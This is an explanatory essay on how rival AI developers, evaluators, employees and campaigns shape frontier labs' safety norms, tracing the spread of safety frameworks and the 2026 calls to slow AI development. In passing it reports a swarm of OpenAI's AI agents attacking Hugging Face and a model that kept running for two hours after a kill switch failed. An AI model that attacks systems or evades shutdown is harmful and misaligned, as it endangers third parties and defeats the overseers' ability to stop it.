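# How AI developers and other actors without regulatory power change rival developers' safety norms

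## What a safety norm is, and who can change one without legal power

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade association, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Many of the developers' safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, began as company policy, not law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and describes the developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates on the most capable systems. Developers adopt such commitments, copy them from rivals and sometimes withdraw them, and people with no legal authority over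 the companies try to influence these decisions.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called the step unilateral and asked governments to require other companies to match it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day, "We will do the same," though nobody had ordered OpenAI to (quoted in LBC, *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but made no explicit commitment.

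### What makes a practice a norm

In *Diagnosing Norms* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that individuals prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network follow it and most people in that network believe one ought to follow it. The first belief is an empirical expectation, and the second is a normative expectation. The reference network is the set of people whose behaviour and opinions affect a person's choice to follow the rule. For a frontier developer, this network is probably small, made up of a few rivals and the researchers it hopes to hire.

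An earlier version, in Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), is more formal. Take a population *P*, a rule *R* and a type of situation *S*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if enough members of *P* know that *R* applies in *S*, and each of them prefers to conform provided that he or she believes that

- (a) enough of *P* conforms to *R* in *S*, and
- (b) enough of *P* expects him or her to conform, and perhaps stands ready to punish or reward.

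Bicchieri calls these members conditional followers. The population actually follows the norm only if enough conditional followers believe that (a) and (b) hold.

A norm can therefore exist while nobody obeys it. For example, five developers might each be willing to hold back a model for an outside safety test if three others did the same, but none does so because each is convinced that the others won't. Developers also differ in how many rivals must adopt a norm before they will adopt it too. This number is a developer's adoption threshold.

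Expectations matter most where interests conflict. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose cooperating means spending an extra month on safety tests. Skipping the month gives a player more whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both players skip it and get 1. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently: best if both test, next best if neither does, then skipping while the rival tests, and worst of all testing alone. That player does best by doing whatever the rival does. But a player who stops expecting the rival to test goes back to the original ranking and skips the tests.

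The old game, repeated with each new model, is a race to the bottom, in which being careful makes a developer fall behind, so each developer is less careful. In a race to the top, a developer gains by being more careful than its rivals, so they match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes two parts of this race. A company first shows by its own conduct that careful development is possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to do the same. Such a race can happen without any norm. It increases the benefits of being careful, for example by attracting recruits, whereas a norm changes what developers prefer to do when the benefits stay the same.

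People disagree about whether market forces do enough to raise safety norms. Amodei calls the effects very strong, but concedes that they work best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that there is a race to the bottom, points out that Anthropic is currently winning it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September 2026 that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest by the law firm Fladgate.

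### Norms and their neighbours

A safety norm is a safety practice that developers follow partly because they expect rivals to follow it and expect to be criticized if they don't. This definition is looser than Bicchieri's. It says "partly" because company executives rarely act on one motive. It still helps to ask her diagnostic question, which is whether people would keep following the practice if most of those around them stopped.

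Developers would keep up a habit even if every rival gave it up. For example, engineers save copies of a half-trained model because a crash could otherwise destroy weeks of work.

A commitment is a developer's public statement that it will do something, whether or not it follows through. A commitment is unilateral if its stated terms don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's pledge was unilateral when Amodei published it. It could become a norm only as developers came to expect the pledged practice from one another.

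A technical standard is a written specification, such as a format for reporting test results. A developer may adopt the format simply because using the same one as other developers saves trouble. Bicchieri classes conventions like this as descriptive norms, which people follow because others do, without feeling that they ought to. A developer who departs from the convention bears the inconvenience, and others need not object.

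A contract binds the parties that signed it, and a court can enforce it regardless of what they expect of each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. That agreement is closer to a contract than to a norm. A law applies even to developers that never agreed to it, and officials impose the penalty for breaking it. The penalties for breaking a norm are informal, and Bicchieri lists gossip, open censure and ostracism among them.

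Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from one developer (the first mover) to others (the followers), where earlier adoption makes later adoption more likely. Two developers that adopt the same practice in the same week may be reacting to the same event rather than to each other. Altman said in his reply to Amodei that OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks, and Amodei's essay cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI might have acted just as soon without Anthropic's example, or it might have acted later.

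### Who can press for a change

A non-governing actor is anyone who cannot compel a developer by law. Such actors can influence a developer through what they give it or withhold from it.

| Actor | What it can offer | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | A working example, joint testing, a promise to match | Its own restraint, its cooperation |
| Evaluator | A credible outside finding about a model or a safeguard | Its staff, its name, a favourable report |
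| Employees | Scarce skill, inside knowledge | Their labour, their silence |
| Campaign | Public credit, a clear demand that others can repeat | Its approval, and with it freedom from bad publicity |
| Rating body | A good grade beside rivals' grades | The good grade |
| Customers | Revenue, a reference for other buyers | Renewal of the contract |
| Investors | Capital, votes for management | Capital, votes for management |

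A rival can supply expertise that few outsiders have. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each had relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Either company could have refused to take part and can still decline to repeat the exercise.

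Evaluators are in a weaker position than their public standing suggests. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the best known, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly nonprofit. Who will pay them and how much access they will get is still unsettled. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to examine a model can threaten to walk away, but leaving would end its access to the model.

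Employees can resign in protest or act together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the week of Amodei's essay and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports many responses from other researchers and from lawmakers of both parties. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for a slower pace. They addressed it to the US government, which suggests that they doubted their employers would slow down on their own.

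Any of these actors can also push developers to be less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed to go public when they endorsed a slowdown, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* asked how investors eager for profits would react.

### Four levels of adoption

Saying that a developer "has adopted" a norm can mean very different things. An invented example is the shutdown drill, a practice in which a developer rehearses stopping every running copy of a model within ten minutes. Such a drill is plausible, since Fladgate's digest records that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

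1. **Endorsed in words.** The chief executive tells an interviewer that every serious developer ought to hold shutdown drills.
2. **Written into policy.** The company publishes a rule: four drills a year, a limit of ten minutes, and a named manager who must report any failure to the board.
3. **Carried out.** Engineers hold the drills, record the times and repair what goes wrong.
4. **Carried out and checked by outsiders.** An evaluator picks the date without warning, watches the drill and publishes the time, including when it is forty minutes.

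Developers need not take the levels in order. Engineers might run drills for years without a published policy, but rivals would then see nothing to match and no expectation would form. A policy without drills is more troublesome, because rivals see the policy and may believe that everyone else is practising. Bicchieri notes that where people cannot observe one another's conduct, a norm can have public support even though people often break it in private. She hypothesises that such norms may last longer than others for this reason, but decay very quickly once the extent of the deviation becomes public. If she is right, an outside check helps a norm that developers are following but may end one that they are not.

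### Three cases at the boundary

An actor is non-governing if it cannot use the law to force a developer to comply with its request or to penalize the developer for refusing.

Some government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models before release but cannot block them. The British institute has public money and official standing, but it influences developers as an evaluator does, through its expertise and findings that others will take seriously. This counts as influence without legal power so long as no other part of government acts on those findings. Australia's plans show how that condition can fail. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that would enforce safety duties with significant penalties, while the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. A developer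 that ignored the institute would then risk a fine from the regulator.

The United States may already be past that point. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills that would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. They think one bill's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now. If they are right, a bad result in a federal test has more force than an evaluator's finding would have alone.

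When a head of government requests a voluntary pledge, the request does not count as influence by an actor without legal power. In late September 2026 President Trump presented AI companies with a voluntary accord that encouraged them to take on an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Refusing would have broken no law, but executives know when they sign that a president commands agencies that can make trouble for a company in other ways. The request also became firmer. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House had set 31 December as the deadline for hiring auditors. The signatories' later influence on one another can count, for instance if one goes well beyond the text and the rest feel obliged to keep up. The accord also makes it harder to tell why a developer made a later promise. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators more than two weeks before the accord, but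 a developer that made the same promise in October may have been responding to Anthropic, the president or both.

A trade association that can expel members still counts as an actor without legal power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and to help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. It gives no conditions for removing a member. If the Forum did expel a company for abandoning its safety reviews, the company would lose some reputation and access to the information that members share, but it could still release its next model right away.

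Expulsion from an industry body has legal force when the law makes membership compulsory. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies have been planning a body modeled on FINRA. It would start without legal backing, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intend to launch it without government oversight. Its influence would count as non-legal until a statute made membership a condition of releasing a model. In the meantime, competition law limits the terms rivals may set together, and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies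 that ask for exemptions from it.

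## How written safety frameworks spread, and how to tell influence from coincidence

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a practice spreading among frontier developers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. No developer had one at the start of 2023, but thirteen had published one by December 2026, most of them before any law required it.

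Written safety frameworks are built mainly from if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as promises to respond in a specific way once a model reaches a capability level fixed in advance. For example, a developer might test whether its model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and add filters before releasing it.

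### Thirteen frameworks in three years

The idea of a "responsible scaling policy" came from outside the AI companies. The evaluator METR and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, developed it in 2023 and pitched it to developers. Karnofsky hoped that companies would work harder to meet safety goals they had set publicly, because missing them would be embarrassing. He also hoped that legislators could later draw on practices companies had already tried, and that developers would come to agree on which capabilities were dangerous. A voluntary pause in AI development was not a core aim. METR's proposal allowed a developer to continue despite unacceptable risk if less careful rivals were rushing ahead, provided the developer admitted to its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

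Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety procedures. It removed that promise in February 2026. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

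Four days later, an AI summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments opened in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The original sixteen were to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Korean internet company Naver and the American coding start-up Magic published within six weeks of the Seoul summit. No other developer joined them for seven months, and then seven published between 3 and 17 February 2025.

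Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected the public versions of these documents and counted twelve developers with a framework, none of them Chinese. METR had listed the same twelve in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek as of 3 June 2026. DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026 (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026), which brings the total to thirteen.

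| First published | Developer | Latest version by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic (US) | 3.4, July 2026 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI (US) | 2, April 2025 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind (UK) | 3.1, April 2026 |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver (South Korea) | 2.0, July 2026 |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic (US) | First version |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta (US) | 2, April 2026 |
| February 2025 | G42 (United Arab Emirates) | First version |
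| February 2025 | Cohere (Canada) | First version |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft (US) | February 2026 |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon (US) | First version |
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | xAI (US) | June 2026 |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia (US) | First version |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek (China) | Not yet published |

A looser definition would give a higher number. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Tencent has an AI safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations, and that Alibaba has governance principles such as reliability and human oversight. The table leaves out both companies because neither description mentions capability thresholds.

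### What the frameworks share and where they differ

METR compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each contained. Several developers have since revised theirs.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
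| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

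Every developer promised safeguards, oversight and updates in some form. Fewer committed to stopping work, or to testing a model hard enough to find its full capabilities. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contained all nine elements, while Cohere's contained four.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's focused mostly on everyday harms, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outcomes.

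Even when developers name the same danger, they set different thresholds for it. Anthropic's first threshold for biological and similar weapons covered significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "High" threshold also covered help to novices, but measured it against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level covered meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to a PhD-level expert with a novel one. A model that helped experts design a novel threat but was useless to novices would reach Microsoft's "High" level, but not the Anthropic or OpenAI thresholds.

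DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with other developers' models and places it in one of three tiers in each of four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model in the lowest tier is weaker in that area than the strongest model whose weights anyone can already download, and DeepSeek may release its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A model in the middle tier matches or beats the best downloadable model but falls short of the frontier. A model in the top tier is at or beyond the frontier, and DeepSeek will release its weights only if it finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its "red lines". An internal ethics committee must approve releases in the upper two tiers. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek tests the weights without the protections that run on its own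 servers, because people who download a model don't get those protections.

Under this arrangement, DeepSeek's caution depends directly on what its rivals release. Whenever another company releases a stronger downloadable model, DeepSeek's lowest tier expands, so a model that needed the committee's approval in December might not need it the following summer.

### Four tests of influence

Anthropic adopted a framework first and twelve others followed, but the order alone doesn't show that its example made them more likely to adopt one. Four tests help determine whether it did.

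1. Timing: the follower acted after the first mover, soon enough to have been responding to it, and no other event explains the date equally well.
2. Copied content: the follower's version shares details with the first mover's that the follower would probably not have invented or taken from someone else.
3. Testimony: people at the follower say that the first mover's example affected their decision, ideally when they gain nothing by saying so.
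4. Counterfactual: without the first mover, the follower would probably have adopted the practice later, in another form or not at all.

The counterfactual is what influence means, and nobody can observe it directly. The other tests supply evidence about it.

#### Timing

OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic. Both had time to read Anthropic's policy before writing theirs. But governments were also pressing these companies during this period. On 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its framework, the White House obtained voluntary pledges from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their models tested before release for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to protect unreleased model weights.

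The British government then asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The companies' answers appeared on 27 October, along with official guidance on what such policies should contain. A day earlier, OpenAI had announced that a new team was writing a "risk-informed development policy". That was five weeks after Anthropic's framework and one week before the summit, so the timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to either Anthropic or governments. Anthropic was subject to the American pledge and the British request, and may have been responding to governments too.

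For the later adopters, the timing is evidence against Anthropic's influence. The Paris deadline explains why seven companies published within about two weeks of each other, while Anthropic's framework was already 17 months old by February 2025 and doesn't explain the clustering.

#### Copied content

The frameworks resemble one another closely, but METR's influence on each developer could be the reason. METR invented the concept and approached several developers with it. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it also offers companies help with their frameworks and links to example drafts. Two developers that each borrowed from METR would end up with similar policies even if neither had read the other's.

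Odd details are therefore better evidence than general structure. One such detail is how much a model may change before the developer must test it again. Anthropic's figure was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. Naver's framework, published a month later, aimed in the wording that Zhu reproduces for tests every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. The matching figures suggest that Naver borrowed from Google DeepMind, though Naver applied the sixfold threshold to performance rather than effective compute. If so, Google DeepMind, which had itself followed Anthropic, was influencing another developer within weeks.

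DeepSeek's document seems to have a different source. Its four risk areas are the same four that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out. It also calls its subject "systemic risk", the term in EU law, and like the code it asks for a margin of safety. Its drafters had probably read the code, or another company's attempt to comply with it.

Developers also chose not to copy many of the stronger provisions in their rivals' published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and found that the median score was about 18%, and that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%.

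#### Testimony

When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it reviewed its earlier hopes for influence. It counted the spread of frameworks as a success, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months and that governments had begun to require them. It had also hoped that capability thresholds would create agreement about the risks, but it was less satisfied with the results. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous, and governments had moved slowly.

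This is weak evidence about OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic benefits from being seen as the company that others follow and wasn't present when they decided. "Within months" also only repeats the timing test.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more mixed personal verdict. He thought the policy had made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He saw some success in building a common understanding of risk. He also thought that the requirement to have a framework was a substantial part of the most promising AI legislation, but that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his view, legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do.

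Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how a race to the top works. He once expected companies to compete over the text of their policies, but now expects committed employees at a few companies to do good work under those policies, and rivals to then match whatever outsiders can see.

A follower's account of what influenced it would be stronger evidence, and DeepSeek has given a short one. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek said that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. The statement is believable because a company competing with American developers has little to gain by crediting foreign ideas. But DeepSeek credited a whole field, to which METR, Anthropic, several governments and many academics have contributed.

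#### What would probably have happened otherwise

One way to estimate the counterfactual is to compare the periods before and after the Seoul summit. From September 2023 until just before the summit, any developer could read Anthropic's framework and copy it. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind did anything similar, and both were also dealing with METR's proposal and government requests. Nine more developers published frameworks within nine months after the summit.

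Another way to tell influence from coincidence is to compare companies. All twelve developers with a framework in December 2025 had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek was the first to adopt one without having signed, two and a half years after the summit. This suggests that the promise made at Seoul did more than Anthropic's example to bring in the later adopters. The comparison is imperfect, because companies that already intended to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. Signing also didn't always lead to a framework. Of the twenty signatories on METR's list, six had published nothing by December 2025, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

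DeepSeek's safety policy could have had several causes. In December 2024, DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed a set of domestic safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the global industry's. It had therefore endorsed the practice in words about two years before it published a policy. In the meantime, the Chinese government had become more demanding. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that in early November 2026 the country's top economic planner said it was speeding up new safety standards.

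The research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's national safety framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, so DeepSeek wasn't simply obeying a rule. But a company may publish its own policy to show officials that they don't need to write a stricter one. Rivals' recent decisions may also have influenced DeepSeek. Liu mentions its policy alongside OpenAI's statement of 18 November that it had paused some internal training and Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. The dates are close, but Liu does not report that either decision influenced DeepSeek.

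#### How much credit Anthropic deserves

METR and Karnofsky have the best claim to the idea of a written safety framework. Anthropic was the first to show that a company competing at the frontier could publish one and keep releasing models, which no evaluator could have shown. Its example probably led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish their frameworks sooner and made those frameworks more alike. Given the pressure from METR and governments, both companies would probably have published something comparable by the Seoul summit anyway.

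Anthropic's influence on the other developers was mostly indirect. By May 2024 three leading companies had frameworks, so the governments at Seoul could ask for a kind of document that already existed, and signatories couldn't easily object that it was impossible to write. Influence that passes through a government no longer comes only from actors without legal power. The British and South Korean governments couldn't force most of the signatories to do anything, but executives have reasons to avoid refusing a government in public, as with President Trump's accord of September 2026.

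### When frameworks became law

Many of these companies are now legally required to have a framework. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within thirty days and justify the change.

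New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its requirements were due to begin on 1 January 2027.

The European Union took a less direct route. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way to comply is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers in August 2026.

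Zhu's record of dates and wording shows this effect. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. On 30 December, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the California law's term. In June 2026 the company replaced a numerical limit on how often its models may give dishonest answers in a test with language about "systemic risk" that resembles the EU code. Microsoft weakened a voluntary commitment to match a legal minimum. It had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations.

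Once a law applies, a new framework is very weak evidence that rivals influenced the developer. Norm diffusion predicts that a developer is more likely to publish if others have, but a law makes publication nearly certain either way. The same problem begins before a law takes effect, because companies prepare for rules they see coming. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and officials and experts were already drafting the code when seven companies published in February 2025. New frameworks are therefore good evidence of voluntary diffusion only from September 2023 to about the middle of 2024, when just a handful of developers adopted them.

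Voluntary influence can still show in what developers do beyond the legal minimum. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to list each commitment they change, but Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with five of the six revisions of its main policy since May 2025. It explained the other revision, the February 2026 rewrite, in an announcement. Where developers described their changes in other ways, such as in a blog post or change log, Zhu found that 64% of the material changes were missing or only vaguely indicated. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind also began to publish marked-up versions, Anthropic's example might be the reason, since current laws would not explain it.

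## Agenda-setting: deciding which questions rivals must answer

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions rivals must answer in public, and in what terms. The term comes from research on the news. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. Their answers closely matched how much coverage each issue had received.

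Unlike persuasion, agenda-setting can work on a rival that never changes its mind. A rival that rejects a proposal still has to explain why, and others can later quote those reasons back to it. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic rejected OpenAI's proposal for a common limit on AI development, but published confidential training figures while explaining its refusal.

Setting the agenda usually takes four steps. Someone names a problem, offers a concrete practice that would reduce it, supplies terms for discussing the practice, and makes it awkward for a developer to say nothing. Different people can take different steps. With safety frameworks, METR and Karnofsky supplied the practice and the phrase "responsible scaling policy". The British government's request before the Bletchley Park summit then made it conspicuous if a developer said nothing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided the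 phrase, but they still had to say what they would do if a model became dangerous.

If nobody proposes a concrete practice, companies can respond without changing what they do. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, attached no specific request, so the signatories committed to nothing that anyone could check.

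### The norm life cycle

The best-known account of how a campaign becomes a norm comes from international relations. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper behaviour, persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. They draw attention to an issue by naming and dramatising it, and usually work through an organisation. In the cascade that follows, other states adopt the norm quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy and their peers' esteem. The norm is internalised when officials and professionals take it for granted and stop debating it.

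Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states. In the campaign against anti-personnel land mines, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states join also matters, because a ban on mines achieves little without the countries that make and use them. Finnemore and Sikkink call these countries critical states.

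The theory's description of emergence fits AI companies fairly well, but the rest of it fits less well. A third of the five leading developers is one or two companies, compared with more than 60 governments for a third of the world's states. Nearly every leading developer is also critical, because one company that keeps racing can undo the others' restraint.

The motives differ too. Finnemore and Sikkink say norm entrepreneurs are motivated by altruism, empathy and commitment to an idea. Amodei may have all three motives, but he also runs a company that gains or loses from the rules he proposes. Internalisation is harder to find among AI companies. Anthropic, for example, dropped its own promise to pause less than two and a half years after making it. A government can also cut the cycle short for companies by passing a law, whereas states have no government above them.

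### Two requests to slow down

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, among them Elon Musk, called on all AI labs to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

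Altman had to address the letter's call for a pause, but he didn't accept it. In April 2023 he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Amodei's September 2026 essay got a much warmer reception. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and Musk said "Dario is right". The Indian Express reports that Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, said the essay pointed towards the right path but the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for the company's own models.

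| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A nonprofit, with researchers and Musk | The chief executive of a leading developer |
| Immediate request to companies | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | Admit embedded evaluators |
| What the proposer did first | Nothing comparable, as it trained no models | Committed Anthropic to the same step |
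| Main evidence of danger | Mostly forecasts | A real attack by AI agents, and AI's growing part in AI research |
| Response | No leading developer paused | OpenAI matched the step; Musk and Hassabis gave general support |

Amodei attributes the difference to the technology. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This may explain why he changed his mind, but not why rivals endorsed his essay within days. Several events that summer could explain the endorsements.

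At the end of July, AI company employees petitioned the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The petition had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Amodei took his central phrase from the petition and linked to it. The employees also showed executives what many of their own staff wanted. But they addressed the petition to the government, so companies had no specific request to accept or refuse.

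News of the attack on Hugging Face came at about the same time. On ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, the writer Jasmine Sun said that mainstream journalists had long dismissed AI safety as speculation, and that an attack on a real company changed many of their minds. Sun recalled that the attack was not yet huge news in mid-August, and that concern rose after new reports showed it was worse than people had thought. That rise in concern fits the timing of the September essay. The attack also made the problem hard for OpenAI to dismiss, because the agents involved were its own.

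OpenAI's leaders had already been moving in Amodei's direction. Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out the company's plans on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit*. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 6 September in his essay "An Alien Mind". He argued that labs had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards. Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, objected that the plan needed specifics. So when Altman agreed with Amodei six days after the essay, he was agreeing with something close to his own company's view. Amodei had added a specific step that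 a rival could accept the same day.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before the essay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Musicians such as Sheryl Crow soon posted about it as well. The resignation helps explain why the executives spoke that week, when silence would have looked like indifference. It explains less about what they said, because OpenAI's leaders were already moving towards a slower pace.

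Anthropic's market position probably helped as well. A company that is behind gains from a pause, so rivals can dismiss its request for one as a way to catch up. Anthropic was ahead and risked losing its lead, although a coordinated slowdown might also have protected that lead.

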